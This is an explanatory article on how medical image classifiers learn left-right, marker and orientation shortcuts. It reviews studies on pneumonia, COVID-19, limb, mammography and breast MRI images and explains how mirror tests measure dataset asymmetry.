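# Left-right and orientation shortcuts in medical image classifiers

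## What counts as a side or orientation shortcut?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest radiograph or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for the presence of a disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are very large formulas whose numerical settings (weights) are learned from labelled examples. A classifier can perform well for reasons that have little to do with disease. If most of the diseased images in its training collection show the left side of the body, carry an "L" in the corner, or are upside down relative to the other images, the network can separate diseased from healthy images fairly well by side or orientation alone, and it may end up relying on that. A network that does so will fail at a hospital whose images don't follow the same pattern.

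Laterality is the side of the patient, left or right, to which an image or finding belongs. Orientation is how the image is rotated or reflected relative to the usual way of displaying it. Mirroring a radiograph of a left knee changes its orientation but not its laterality, even though the image then looks like a right knee.

### How radiographs show left and right

Radiologists conventionally view a frontal radiograph as if the patient were facing them. The patient's right therefore appears on the viewer's left, and the heart, which lies mostly left of the midline, appears towards the right of the image. Some brain-imaging software follows the opposite convention. Film radiographs were also easy to hang backwards on a light box because the sheets are transparent. Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning*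 that digital detectors, unlike film, cannot take an exposure from the wrong side. However, software can still mirror the image afterwards.

A side marker is the "L" or "R" that tells the reader which side of the patient is which. Radiographers used to place a physical marker beside the patient so that it appeared in the X-ray, but they now increasingly add a digital letter during processing, according to Bell's *Anatomical side marker*, a reference article on the radiology site Radiopaedia. Best practice is still to place a lead letter before exposure, but radiographers often don't. In *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use*, Barry, Kumar and colleagues (2016) checked 400 images from an Australian women's and children's hospital and found a lead marker on 22% of them and a digital one on 72%. Twenty-two images had no marker, and one had the wrong letter. The reporting radiologists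 had not commented on any of these lapses.

In 2002 Finnbogason, Bremmer and Ringertz published two legal cases from neonatal intensive care in which doctors put a chest drain into the wrong side of a baby after taking mobile chest X-rays without side markers. According to Barry and colleagues' summary, one baby died and the other suffered no ill effects once the drain was on the correct side. Quinsten and colleagues describe the baby who died as premature, with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse). A trade-press article, *AI algorithm of knee x-rays aids placement of markers* (Morton, 2022), places that case in Sweden in 2001 and attributes the death to the missing marker. Barry and colleagues don't date the event, and they list the babies' complicated pathologies and critical condition as causes alongside the absent markers.

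Lindroth's *Sydde ihop tjocktarm med urinblåsan*, a 1998 column of disciplinary rulings in the Swedish medical journal *Läkartidningen*, describes such a mistake, though its title refers to an unrelated case. A premature baby in northern Sweden had trouble breathing. None of the chest films carried a marker, and a radiology nurse hung them the wrong way round. The doctor, working in the middle of the night, diagnosed right-sided pneumonia, and the baby received a drain on the right. A control film an hour and a half later revealed the error. The disciplinary board admonished the doctor, partly because the liver was visible on the wrong side of the picture, which should have alerted the doctor. The anatomy therefore contained the information that the marker should have supplied. The column mentions no death, and this may or may not be one of the two cases from 2002.

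### How a classifier acquires a shortcut

In a simple example of training, Quinsten and colleagues taught a network only to identify whether a radiograph showed a left or right knee. They started with ResNet-34, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and collected 2,892 knee radiographs labelled "left" or "right". The network processes the images 32 at a time and outputs a probability for each label. A loss function then assigns a penalty to each answer. This is usually cross-entropy, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct label, so a confident right answer receives almost no penalty and a confident wrong one receives a large penalty. An optimisation procedure then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After thirty passes through the collection, the researchers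 stopped training and tested the network on radiographs it had not been trained on.

The same procedure can train a diagnostic classifier if the labels are changed to "disease" and "no disease". The loss depends only on the classifier's answer, not on which part of the image the answer came from.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease and fails when the correlation changes. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) similarly defines it as a correlation that is predictive in training but has no causal relation to the task. Chest drains are a standard example. Doctors insert them to treat pneumothorax, so a visible drain correlates with the diagnosis, but the untreated patients who most need the classifier don't have one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez,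 Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect using AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. Its pneumothorax classifier reached 0.85 when all the positive test images showed a drain and 0.77 when none did. This comparison does not fully isolate the drain's effect, since treated and untreated patients may also differ in how much of the lung has collapsed.

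As an invented example, suppose a training collection holds 500 images with a disease and 500 without, each carrying a side marker. The marker is "L" on 450 of the images with the disease and 50 of those without, and "R" on the rest. The rule "L means disease" is right on 900 of the 1,000 images. At a hospital where the marker is independent of the disease and half the patients are sick, the same rule is right 50% of the time, whatever share of the images carries an "L". A second rule, based on the lesion itself, which is hard to see, is right 80% of the time on both the training collection and the hospital's images.

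Training uses no images from the second hospital, so it compares the candidates only on the first collection, where the marker is better. If each rule's predicted probability matches its accuracy (90% for the marker and 80% for the lesion), the average cross-entropy is 0.33 for the marker and 0.50 for the lesion. Combining both cues lowers it further. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the two cues err independently among the sick and among the healthy, and that half of the images at the new hospital carry an "L".

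| Rule | Average loss in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| "L means disease" | 0.33 | 90% | 50% |
| Lesion | 0.50 | 80% | 80% |
| Both, weighted to fit the training data | 0.25 | 90% | 50% |

The mixture is probably closest to what a real network would learn. It follows the letter whenever letter and lesion disagree, so its yes-or-no answers at the new hospital are no better than chance. Its AUC there would still be 0.65, because the lesion shifts the score slightly. Reliance on a shortcut comes in degrees, and a classifier can depend heavily on a marker while also having learned something about the disease.

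The marker also tends to dominate because of the order in which the model learns. In a simple model that starts out undecided and takes the two cues as yes/no inputs, the first update has a gradient of 0.40 for the marker and 0.30 for the lesion. Once the model has fitted the marker, it already classifies most images correctly and fairly confidently, so they contribute little to the next update, and the gradient for the lesion drops to about 0.11. The imbalance is greater in a real network, which has to learn to detect lesions from pixels, using examples that vary in size, place and contrast, whereas a letter has nearly the same shape in nearly the same corner every time.

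Shortcuts are not inevitable. If the letter had matched the disease in only 60% of the training images, the lesion would have been the better predictor from the first step. Müller and Berens likewise found that reliance on shortcuts depended on how strongly the confounding feature correlated with the label in training. They also illustrate a more severe change than the one above, in which the correlation reverses between training and use. In the invented example, a full reversal would reduce the marker rule's accuracy to 10%.

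### Invariance and equivariance

A classifier *f* is invariant to a transformation *T*, such as a reflection, if applying *T* to an image *x* leaves the output unchanged, so that *f*(*Tx*) = *f*(*x*). A pathologist's glass slide has no right way up, so rotating it by ninety degrees should not change the tumour score for the tissue on it.

Equivariance means that the output changes predictably with the image: *f*(*Tx*) = *S f*(*x*), where *S* is the matching change in the output. A program that reports "pneumothorax, left" should report "pneumothorax, right" after a reflection, so this output should not be invariant. Often one program needs both properties, because reflection should change its answer to which lung has collapsed but not its answer to whether one has. Whether a classifier should ignore side or preserve it for a given purpose depends largely on where the cue comes from.

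### Where the cues come from

**Markers and text.** The letter on a radiograph comes from the radiographer and is almost never evidence of disease. The exception is situs inversus, a congenital condition in which the heart and other organs lie on the opposite side from usual. Barry and colleagues show a newborn whose heart and stomach bubble appear on the right side of the chest. Without a marker, a reader cannot easily tell such a patient from an ordinary one whose image someone has mirrored, so the letter is part of the diagnosis. In other cases, the marker's proper use is to identify the side of a finding, and using it to predict the finding is a shortcut. A missing marker can also mislead. In the same audit, just over half of the mobile examinations lacked a marker, against about 6% in the imaging department, and patients who need mobile X-rays are the sickest in the hospital. The audit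 covered only 23 mobile examinations over two days, but it shows how a missing marker could come to predict severe illness. Other text carries the same risk. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues mention preliminary results in which the printed name of the view acted as a shortcut in mammography.

**Position and projection.** Projection is the direction in which the beam crosses the body. The beam usually passes from back to front in patients who can stand, and often from front to back in those who cannot get up, which makes the heart look larger. Both human readers and classifiers need this information, because fluid around a lung collects at the bottom of the chest when a patient stands and spreads out behind the lung when the patient lies down. It becomes a shortcut when lying down itself counts towards a diagnosis, as in COVID-19 networks that learned the patient's position. Rotation of the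 body is a subtler case. According to *Patient rotation chest X-rays and the consequences of misinterpretation in paediatric radiology* (2023), more than half of chest X-rays of newborns in intensive care show rotation, and the side towards which the baby has turned looks abnormally dark, an effect that air from a pneumothorax can also produce.

Normal anatomy can reveal an image's orientation. The heart, liver and stomach bubble all show it in a chest image, and the two halves of the brain differ slightly in shape. In a knee image, the cue is the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg, which lies on the outer side. Departures from the normal pattern are often real evidence of disease, as when air or fluid pushes the heart across the chest, but the normal pattern itself is not. If one hospital supplied all the diseased images and its software stored them mirrored, a heart on the unexpected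 side of the picture would predict disease perfectly, even if every marker were erased.

**The side on which a disease occurs.** Some conditions are more common on one side. Inhaled food, for example, ends up more often in the right lung because the right main airway is wider and steeper. An imbalance that follows from anatomy and holds across hospitals is legitimate evidence, though usually weak. If 55% of the tumours in a paired organ were on the left and healthy images were split evenly, a left-sided image would multiply the odds of disease by 1.1. In the invented collection above, an "L" multiplies them by nine. A classifier that uses a factor of nine where biology supports 1.1 is using a shortcut, even though it associates the correct side with disease. If an imbalance arises only from how someone gathered the images, for example from a surgeon who operates mainly on left hips, the side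 should not change the estimated odds of disease.

**Traces of image processing** are never evidence of disease, and attempts to remove another cue can create them. Quinsten and colleagues had to hide the markers from their knee network, which could otherwise have used the letter to identify the side. A black rectangle over each marker would still have revealed the side by its position, because radiographers place the "R" towards the patient's right and the "L" towards the left. The team instead cropped every training image until no marker remained in view.

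### Three separate questions

Three questions are easy to confuse, though their answers can differ: whether the images contain a left-right signal, whether a network can detect it, and whether a particular diagnostic classifier uses it. After the cropping, the knee network correctly identified the side of every knee in both of its test sets, so the bones contain a signal that a network can detect. This result doesn't show whether a network trained to find arthritis in the same radiographs would use that signal. If arthritis were equally common in the left and right knees of the training collection, and looked the same in both, information about side would not lower the loss, so training would not particularly favor using it. If nine in ten of the arthritic knees were left knees, training would strongly favor using it. Even then, only a test of the finished classifier could establish whether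 it depended on side, and by how much.

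## How do markers and orientation come to stand in for disease?

A side marker can predict disease if hospitals use different markers and the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. In the best-documented cases, the useful cue seems to have been the marker's style or its absence, rather than whether it read "L" or "R".

### Markers that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers on 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's share was higher partly because most of its images were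 portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly because its images were labelled positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility.

The gap is so wide that the hospital alone predicts the label well. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, whatever the images showed, had an AUC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined test images. About nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of those without it came from NIH, so a random image with pneumonia usually ranked above a random image without it.

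A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had supplied none of its training images. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so it did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The combined score was high because telling those two hospitals apart raised it, which doesn't help a doctor who works in one of them.

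A second experiment provides better evidence of harm. The team drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying each hospital's share of the cases. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. A stronger link between hospital and disease therefore raised the internal score and apparently made the classifier worse elsewhere. But the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia images, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap.

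Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital where an image was taken. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Heatmaps, which show the image regions that an explanation method identifies as contributing to the output, particularly highlighted the metal side markers in the corners of the images. These markers often differed between hospitals.

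The network could identify the hospital even without the markers. When each of 100 NIH images was divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated inpatient images from emergency department images within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, without one error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned how the network could tell the departments apart only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text for the side and the portable scanner.

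The heatmaps came from the network that identified the hospital, not from the pneumonia classifier. The study therefore shows that markers can reveal the hospital and that information about the hospital can help a pneumonia classifier, but not that the classifier got this information from the markers. In the doctoral thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) writes that the pneumonia model inferred the hospital from laterality markers, which the experiment did not show.

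### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then separates the sick from the healthy almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a collection to find out what a network learns from it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2021, and the thesis contains a longer account.

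The negative images in the first collection were the 112,120 radiographs in a public NIH repository. The positive ones came from GitHub-COVID, a set of 408 radiographs that volunteers gathered from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. The second collection was meant to be cleaner, with both sources in the Valencia region of Spain. Its 96,270 negative images came from one hospital and its 1,596 positive images from several, though the two sets date from different periods. The main network was DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier.

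Networks trained on the first collection reached an AUC of 0.992 on new images from that collection but only 0.76 on the second. Networks trained on the second collection scored 0.995 on it and 0.70 on the first. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so on outside data the first group lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second lost about 60%.

A network that had learned real signs of disease might also do worse on the Valencia images. Authors who publish a radiograph tend to choose a clear case, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient with a positive test may have normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The performance gap remained, and it also appeared in simpler models and in the nine other network designs in the thesis, including three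 that earlier groups had built for COVID-19.

The researchers then tried to find out which features the networks relied on. Their heatmap method, Expected Gradients, gives each pixel *i* of an image *x* the score

φᵢ(*x*) = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ]

Here *x*′ is a reference image, chosen from the COVID-negative images in the training set, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two images in the proportion α and measures how strongly the network's output *f* responds to a small change in the pixel. It multiplies this by the difference in the pixel's brightness between the two images and averages the result over many reference images and values of α.

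Some of the heatmaps highlighted the lungs, where the disease would be. Many also highlighted side markers, which differed in style between the positive and negative sources, and arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the images taken from publications. Heatmaps also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in these places, and the researchers suspect that these features reflect the patient's position and the direction of the beam.

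In a second method, the team trained one network to alter negative radiographs until another network could no longer distinguish them from positive ones, and a further pair to do the reverse. To discourage unnecessary changes, they added a penalty for failing to restore the original when an image was altered in one direction and then back. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often they had also gained or lost a side marker, or had different brightness along the borders. These networks learned from the image collection and not from the COVID-19 classifier, so on their own they show only what differs between the two sources. But the classifier reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, which means that the changes covered most of what it relied on, though it may not have used all of them.

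The most direct evidence comes from editing images by hand. The researchers swapped the markers on one positive and one negative radiograph. The outputs are in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, so zero means 50%. The output for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%.

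As a control, they repeated the exchange with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of these patches lowered the positive image's output as much as the marker had, and that only four raised the negative image's output more than the marker had. DeGrave reports that the effect also held in a random sample of the radiographs. The swap transferred the whole marker, so it can't separate the effect of the letter from that of its style.

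The shoulders gave a similar result. They tended to appear at the upper border of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners, the network's output rose by about 6.5 in log-odds, from a probability of about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. The network would still have classified the image as negative, but the increase did not come from any change in the lungs.

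Projection, the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the body, is a cue that can mislead a network at a new hospital. In the first collection, the beam passed from front to back in 40% of the images from the negative source and 26% of those from GitHub-COVID. In Valencia, the figures were about 5% for the negative source and 58% for the positive one. A network that had learned from the first collection to treat a front-to-back image as weak evidence of health would be badly wrong in Valencia.

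Other cues are linked to the diagnosis in the same way in both collections, so an outside test can't expose them. In both, men made up a larger share of the positive patients than of the negative ones. The same kind of network, retrained to recognise sex or projection, reached an AUC of at least 0.94 on outside images. Some of the 0.76 may therefore also come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues judge that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their classifiers' performance, but they couldn't measure this because they had no way to remove all the other cues at once.

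DeGrave and colleagues tried removing the markers by cropping every image to its central 75% and retraining, but performance on outside data did not improve. They think it more likely that the images contain many redundant cues, such as the size of the lungs relative to the frame, and that a network deprived of one relies on the others. The alternative explanation, that the markers were unimportant, conflicts with the results of the swaps.

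Better data helped more. The positive and negative images in a third collection came from the same Valencian hospitals over the same period. Although this collection had about one-twentieth as many images as the second, networks trained on it scored 0.80 on the first collection, against 0.70 for those trained on the second. This supports the view that mixing sources was the main problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers similar evidence, although it examines image sharpness and contrast rather than markers. It found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early collection from computer scientists, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

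A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found a lack of clinically viable COVID-19 models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* attributes this largely to shortcuts such as patient position and text on the image.

### Labels on limb radiographs

Markers can also predict disease within a single published collection, even when nobody has combined sick patients from one source with healthy patients from another. Paul Yi and his collaborators showed this in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Interpretation of Upper Extremity Radiographs* (2022), using 40,561 upper-limb radiographs from MURA, a public Stanford collection. Labels in the corners of these images give the side of the body, the technologist's initials, or both.

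The team trained three copies of DenseNet-121 to distinguish normal from abnormal images. The first received the original radiographs. For the second, the researchers covered the labels with black boxes, and for the third they removed the anatomy and left only the labels. A musculoskeletal radiologist then inspected heatmaps for 500 test images, with the results that Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports:

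| Training images | AUC | Where the heatmaps pointed |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiographs | 0.844 | Labels, in 89% of the images |
| Labels covered | 0.857 | Bones and other anatomy, in 91% |
| Labels only | 0.638 | – |

The 0.638 shows that the labels carried a signal a network could read. An abnormal bone can't change a technologist's initials, so the connection must come from how the hospital worked. One guess is that technologists who spent most shifts in the emergency department signed more images of fractures. In the press release on the study, Innovations Report's *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels*, the researchers say they could not determine which aspect of the labels was responsible, so it may have had nothing to do with left and right.

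It is harder to say how much the first network depended on the labels. It must have obtained most of its accuracy from the bones, because its AUC was 0.844, and a classifier that relied mainly on the labels should have scored close to 0.638. Covering the labels raised the AUC by 0.013, a small but statistically significant difference (p = .02). The heatmap figure of 89% doesn't contradict these scores, because a heatmap shows where an image influenced the output and doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost without that region. All the test images came from MURA, so the experiment doesn't show how much the labels would have reduced accuracy at another hospital.

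Heatmaps can look reasonable even when the task makes no medical sense. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes an experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, and its heatmaps were spurious. It could have used any visible feature that correlates with diet, such as signs of age, sex or the clinic that took the image. Accuracy and a reasonable-looking heatmap therefore prove little about what a network has learned. A side marker could have contributed by revealing the clinic, but the network's accuracy is not evidence that it did.

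### Missing markers in mammograms

A view marker on a mammogram is text in the image that gives the side and the direction from which the machine took the picture. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) had 120,112 training exams from Washington University in St. Louis and 16,693 from a British National Health Service database. They erased all the breast tissue, left the markers, and trained a network to predict cancer from what remained, and the network still learned something from the markers.

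The network's AUC was 0.691 (95% confidence interval 0.644 to 0.736) on American screening exams but 0.542 (0.514 to 0.572), barely above chance, on British ones. Tsue and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to recognise missing markers. In the American training images, the cancer rate was 1.2% with a marker and 2.6% without one. In the British images the relationship was weakly reversed, with rates of 20.4% with a marker and 17.7% without one.

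The side of the breast is an unlikely explanation because a screening exam normally covers both breasts. Almost every exam that has markers therefore has both letters, so the letters can't distinguish one woman from another.

However, the study's image counts suggest that its explanation is incomplete. Among the American test images, 43% of those with cancer lacked a marker, compared with 24% of the rest. A rule based only on whether the marker was missing would have an AUC of about 0.59 on those images. The comparison is rough, because the counts include diagnostic exams and the 0.691 refers to whole screening exams, but the network may well have also used something else about the markers.

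Pooling images from the two countries probably strengthened the cue. About three-quarters of the American training images had a marker, compared with fewer than 4% of the British ones, and the British collection contained far more cancer. Across both countries, the cancer rate was about 1.3% in images with a marker and 7.6% in images without one. If the marker-only network trained on the pooled images, as the study's other networks did, a missing marker would have predicted cancer partly because it indicated that the image was British, which is the same mechanism as in the pneumonia study.

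The team did not measure how much an ordinary mammography classifier would have relied on these markers. It removed everything outside the breast before training its main classifier, so it never compared versions with and without them. The paper's discussion lists view markers among four shortcuts that networks used in training, but the marker-only network had nothing else to use. Even with the markers removed, another network could identify which country a mammogram came from with an AUC of 0.954. The main classifier scored 0.945 on both countries combined, but only 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British ones.

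### Breast scans turned upside down

The mammography team randomly flipped some of its training images, but the flips were unrelated to cancer, and none of the studies so far tested whether a network would treat an image's orientation as a sign of disease. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an image's vertical orientation perfectly predicts the diagnosis. The study used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans from Duke University, covering more than 900 women with invasive breast cancer. Each scan has about 250 slices. The task was to decide whether a slice contained tumour, and the researchers discarded slices next to a tumour to keep the two classes clearly distinct.

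The team set aside 150 patients for testing, then built training and validation sets in which every slice with a tumour had one property and every slice without a tumour had another. (Developers hold back a validation set from training and use it to choose among versions of a network.) For most properties, such as ethnicity or the strength of the scanner's magnet, the researchers only had to select suitable patients. For orientation, they flipped images vertically so that slices with a tumour faced up and slices without one faced down.

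The researchers trained two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, on 24,138 such slices. Both reached an accuracy of 1.00 on the validation set and 0.52 on the test set. ResNet-50 scored 0.82 on the same test patients when it was trained on the largest set without a planted correlation. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different random patients. Each time, validation accuracy reached about 100% within the first few passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed near 50%. Validation did not reveal the problem because the validation set contained the same perfect correlation as the training set.

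The PPV and NPV columns in the results also need correcting. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of the network's "tumour" answers that are right, and NPV (negative predictive value) is the share of its "no tumour" answers that are right. For ResNet-50 on the flipped data, the test values are 0.04 for PPV and 1.00 for NPV.

If those headings were accurate, an overall accuracy of 0.52 would mean that only about 2% of the test slices contained a tumour and that the network labelled half of the slices "tumour", almost always wrongly. The same calculation for the unbiased ResNet-50, with values of 0.78 and 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.82, implies that 46% of the slices contained a tumour, and the two percentages cannot both be true of one test set.

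The numbers do fit sensitivity (the share of tumour slices the network detects) and specificity (the share of tumour-free slices it correctly identifies as tumour-free). When a test set has equal numbers of tumour and tumour-free slices, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and every test accuracy in the results matches that average to within rounding.

Under this reading, the network found 4% of the tumour slices and labelled all the other slices "no tumour", probably because every test slice had the orientation it had learned to associate with health. The accuracy of 0.52 therefore mostly reflects how many of the slices had no tumour, rather than random guessing. In a clinic, the same behaviour would mean missing 96% of the slices with cancer. The accuracy also doesn't show whether the network learned anything about tumours. If every image has the same orientation, a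 network can still rank diseased slices slightly above healthy ones while all of its scores fall below the threshold. An AUC would have shown this, but Won and colleagues report only accuracy and the two other columns.

A perfect correlation did not always have this effect. Test accuracy fell to 0.52 for ResNet-50 and 0.55 for the transformer when the team linked tumours to magnet strength, but stayed between 0.69 and 0.77 when it linked them to ethnicity, menopause or the type of surgery. A network relies on a cue instead of the disease only if it can detect the cue easily, and an upside-down image is very easy to detect.

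### Natural and planted correlations

*SpurBreast* shows that standard networks can learn an orientation shortcut, and that they rely on it almost completely when orientation correlates perfectly with the label. It does not estimate how often this happens, because the researchers chose both the flip and how strongly it was linked to the label. The engineered samples in the pneumonia study are also artificial, but less so, because Zech and colleagues changed the proportion of sick patients from each hospital and left the images unaltered.

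The markers were already in the limb radiographs and mammograms, and they already correlated modestly with disease. Labels alone gave an AUC of 0.638 for limbs, and markers alone gave 0.691 and 0.542 for mammograms, whereas the flip in *SpurBreast* would give 1.00. A classifier trained on images like these can therefore improve its predictions by learning the disease as well, as the limb network evidently did.

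The COVID-19 collections fall between the two. Nobody planted the markers, but they matched the diagnosis almost perfectly because researchers took images of sick patients from one place and images of healthy patients from another. The first collection imitated published practice, so it shows fairly well how several groups built their classifiers in 2020, but it is a poor guide to what one hospital's archive would contain.

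Among the studies of ordinary images, only the one on COVID-19 tested whether changing the marker changed a trained diagnostic classifier's output. None of the studies separated the effect of "L" from that of "R", and none found a classifier that treated a mirrored or inverted image as a sign of disease. Their evidence concerns the style and presence of markers and how patients were positioned. The evidence that orientation itself can stand in for the diagnosis comes from an experiment designed to produce that result.

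## How does a mirror test measure asymmetry in a set of images?

A network can treat a mirrored image as a sign of disease only if mirrored images differ recognisably from ordinary ones. The dataset mirror test checks for such a difference by training a network, without any diagnoses, to tell original images from their reflections. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran the test on ordinary photographs and found that a network can do well by detecting traces of how cameras and software process images. This is a risk with medical images too.

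### Running the test

Lin and colleagues started with photographs that they assumed nobody had flipped. They split these into training, validation and test sets, added a horizontally reflected copy of every photograph, and labeled the originals 1 and the reflections 0. They then trained a ResNet-50 to predict the label from one image at a time. The test result is the share of held-out images that the network labels correctly. Half of these images are originals, so guessing gives 50%.

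The researchers then used heatmaps to find the cues. Their method, class activation mapping, divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and scores each cell by how much it contributed to the correct label. They also grouped photographs whose highest-scoring cells had similar features, so that a cue shared by many photographs, such as a wristwatch, would stand out.

Accuracy improved significantly when each photograph and its reflection were in the same training batch. This is probably because the two differ only in left-right orientation, so the rest of their content largely cancels out when the network's weights are updated. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affected accuracy.

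### Visual chirality

In geometry, an object is chiral if no amount of turning or shifting makes it match its mirror image. A hand is chiral and a plain drinking glass is not. Visual chirality is the degree to which a distribution of images differs from the distribution of its mirror images. If *D*(*x*) is the probability of image *x* and *T* is reflection, the distribution is symmetric when

*D*(*x*) = *D*(*T*(*x*))

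for every image *x*. The more this equation fails, the more visually chiral the distribution is. Individual images can be as lopsided as they like, as long as each is exactly as common as its mirror image.

Chiral objects don't always produce a chiral collection. Hands are chiral, but Lin and colleagues note that a collection of hand photographs is close to symmetric because left and right hands are about equally common. Pooling left and right knees can hide an asymmetry in the same way. Conversely, a car is nearly symmetric, but if every photograph in a collection shows the driver's side, the bonnet always points the same way and a network can easily recognise the reflections. A mirror test can therefore detect a convention in how pictures are taken as well as an asymmetry in the objects themselves.

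### From accuracy to asymmetry

The best possible accuracy depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the originals and the reflections. TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018), in *Mimic and Classify*, also give an equivalent definition, which for a mirror test becomes

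TV = ½ Σ |*D*(*x*) − *D*(*T*(*x*))|

where the sum runs over all possible images. As an invented example, suppose every image contains a single dot on the left, in the centre or on the right.

| Position of dot | Share of originals | Share of reflections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Centre | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Right | 10% | 70% | 60 points |

Half the sum of the differences is 60 percentage points, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.6. The best rule is to answer "original" when the dot is on the left and "reflection" when it is on the right, and to guess when it is in the centre. Out of 100 originals, this rule gets 70 right from the left-hand dots and about 10 from guessing. It is equally accurate on the reflections, so its overall accuracy is 80%.

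The general formula, for equal numbers of originals and reflections, is

best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

The best answer for each image *x* is the more probable label, which adds half of the larger of *D*(*x*) and *D*(*T*(*x*)) to the accuracy. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. Over all images, the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to TV, so the accuracy is ½ × (1 + TV).

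A real network may not reach the best possible accuracy, so twice its accuracy minus 1 is only a lower bound on TV. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) adds a correction for the limited number of test images. If a network correctly labels 800 of 1,000 originals and 800 of 1,000 reflections made from other images, the estimate is 0.60, and the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 0.57.

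Some versions of the test have a different maximum accuracy. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) compares the original data with a copy in which each item has undergone a randomly chosen transformation, and one of the choices is to leave the item unchanged. If reflection is the only other choice, half of the "transformed" images are unchanged, so even a perfectly asymmetric collection gives at most 75%. An accuracy of 80% in the version used by Lin and colleagues corresponds to 65% in this one. For the D4 group, the eight rotations and reflections that map a square onto itself, the maximum is 93.75%.

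High accuracy in a mirror test doesn't show that the asymmetry is related to any diagnosis, because the only labels are "original" and "reflection". In a similar test by Lawrence and colleagues, which used rotations of three-dimensional data, a network distinguished original from randomly rotated small molecules with 98.3% accuracy. But the original orientations hardly helped to predict three of the molecules' properties, since replacing them with random ones raised the error by only 2 to 5%. Orientation was more useful in a collection of everyday shapes, where it was enough to name the right category 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation.

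### When the accuracy is close to 50%

Accuracy averages 50% if the collection is perfectly symmetric, but also if the network has failed to learn a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab work out the statistics for any test that trains a classifier to tell two samples apart in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). If the two distributions are identical, the number of correct answers follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. With 1,000 independent test images, an accuracy above about 52.6% would be significant at the 5% level.

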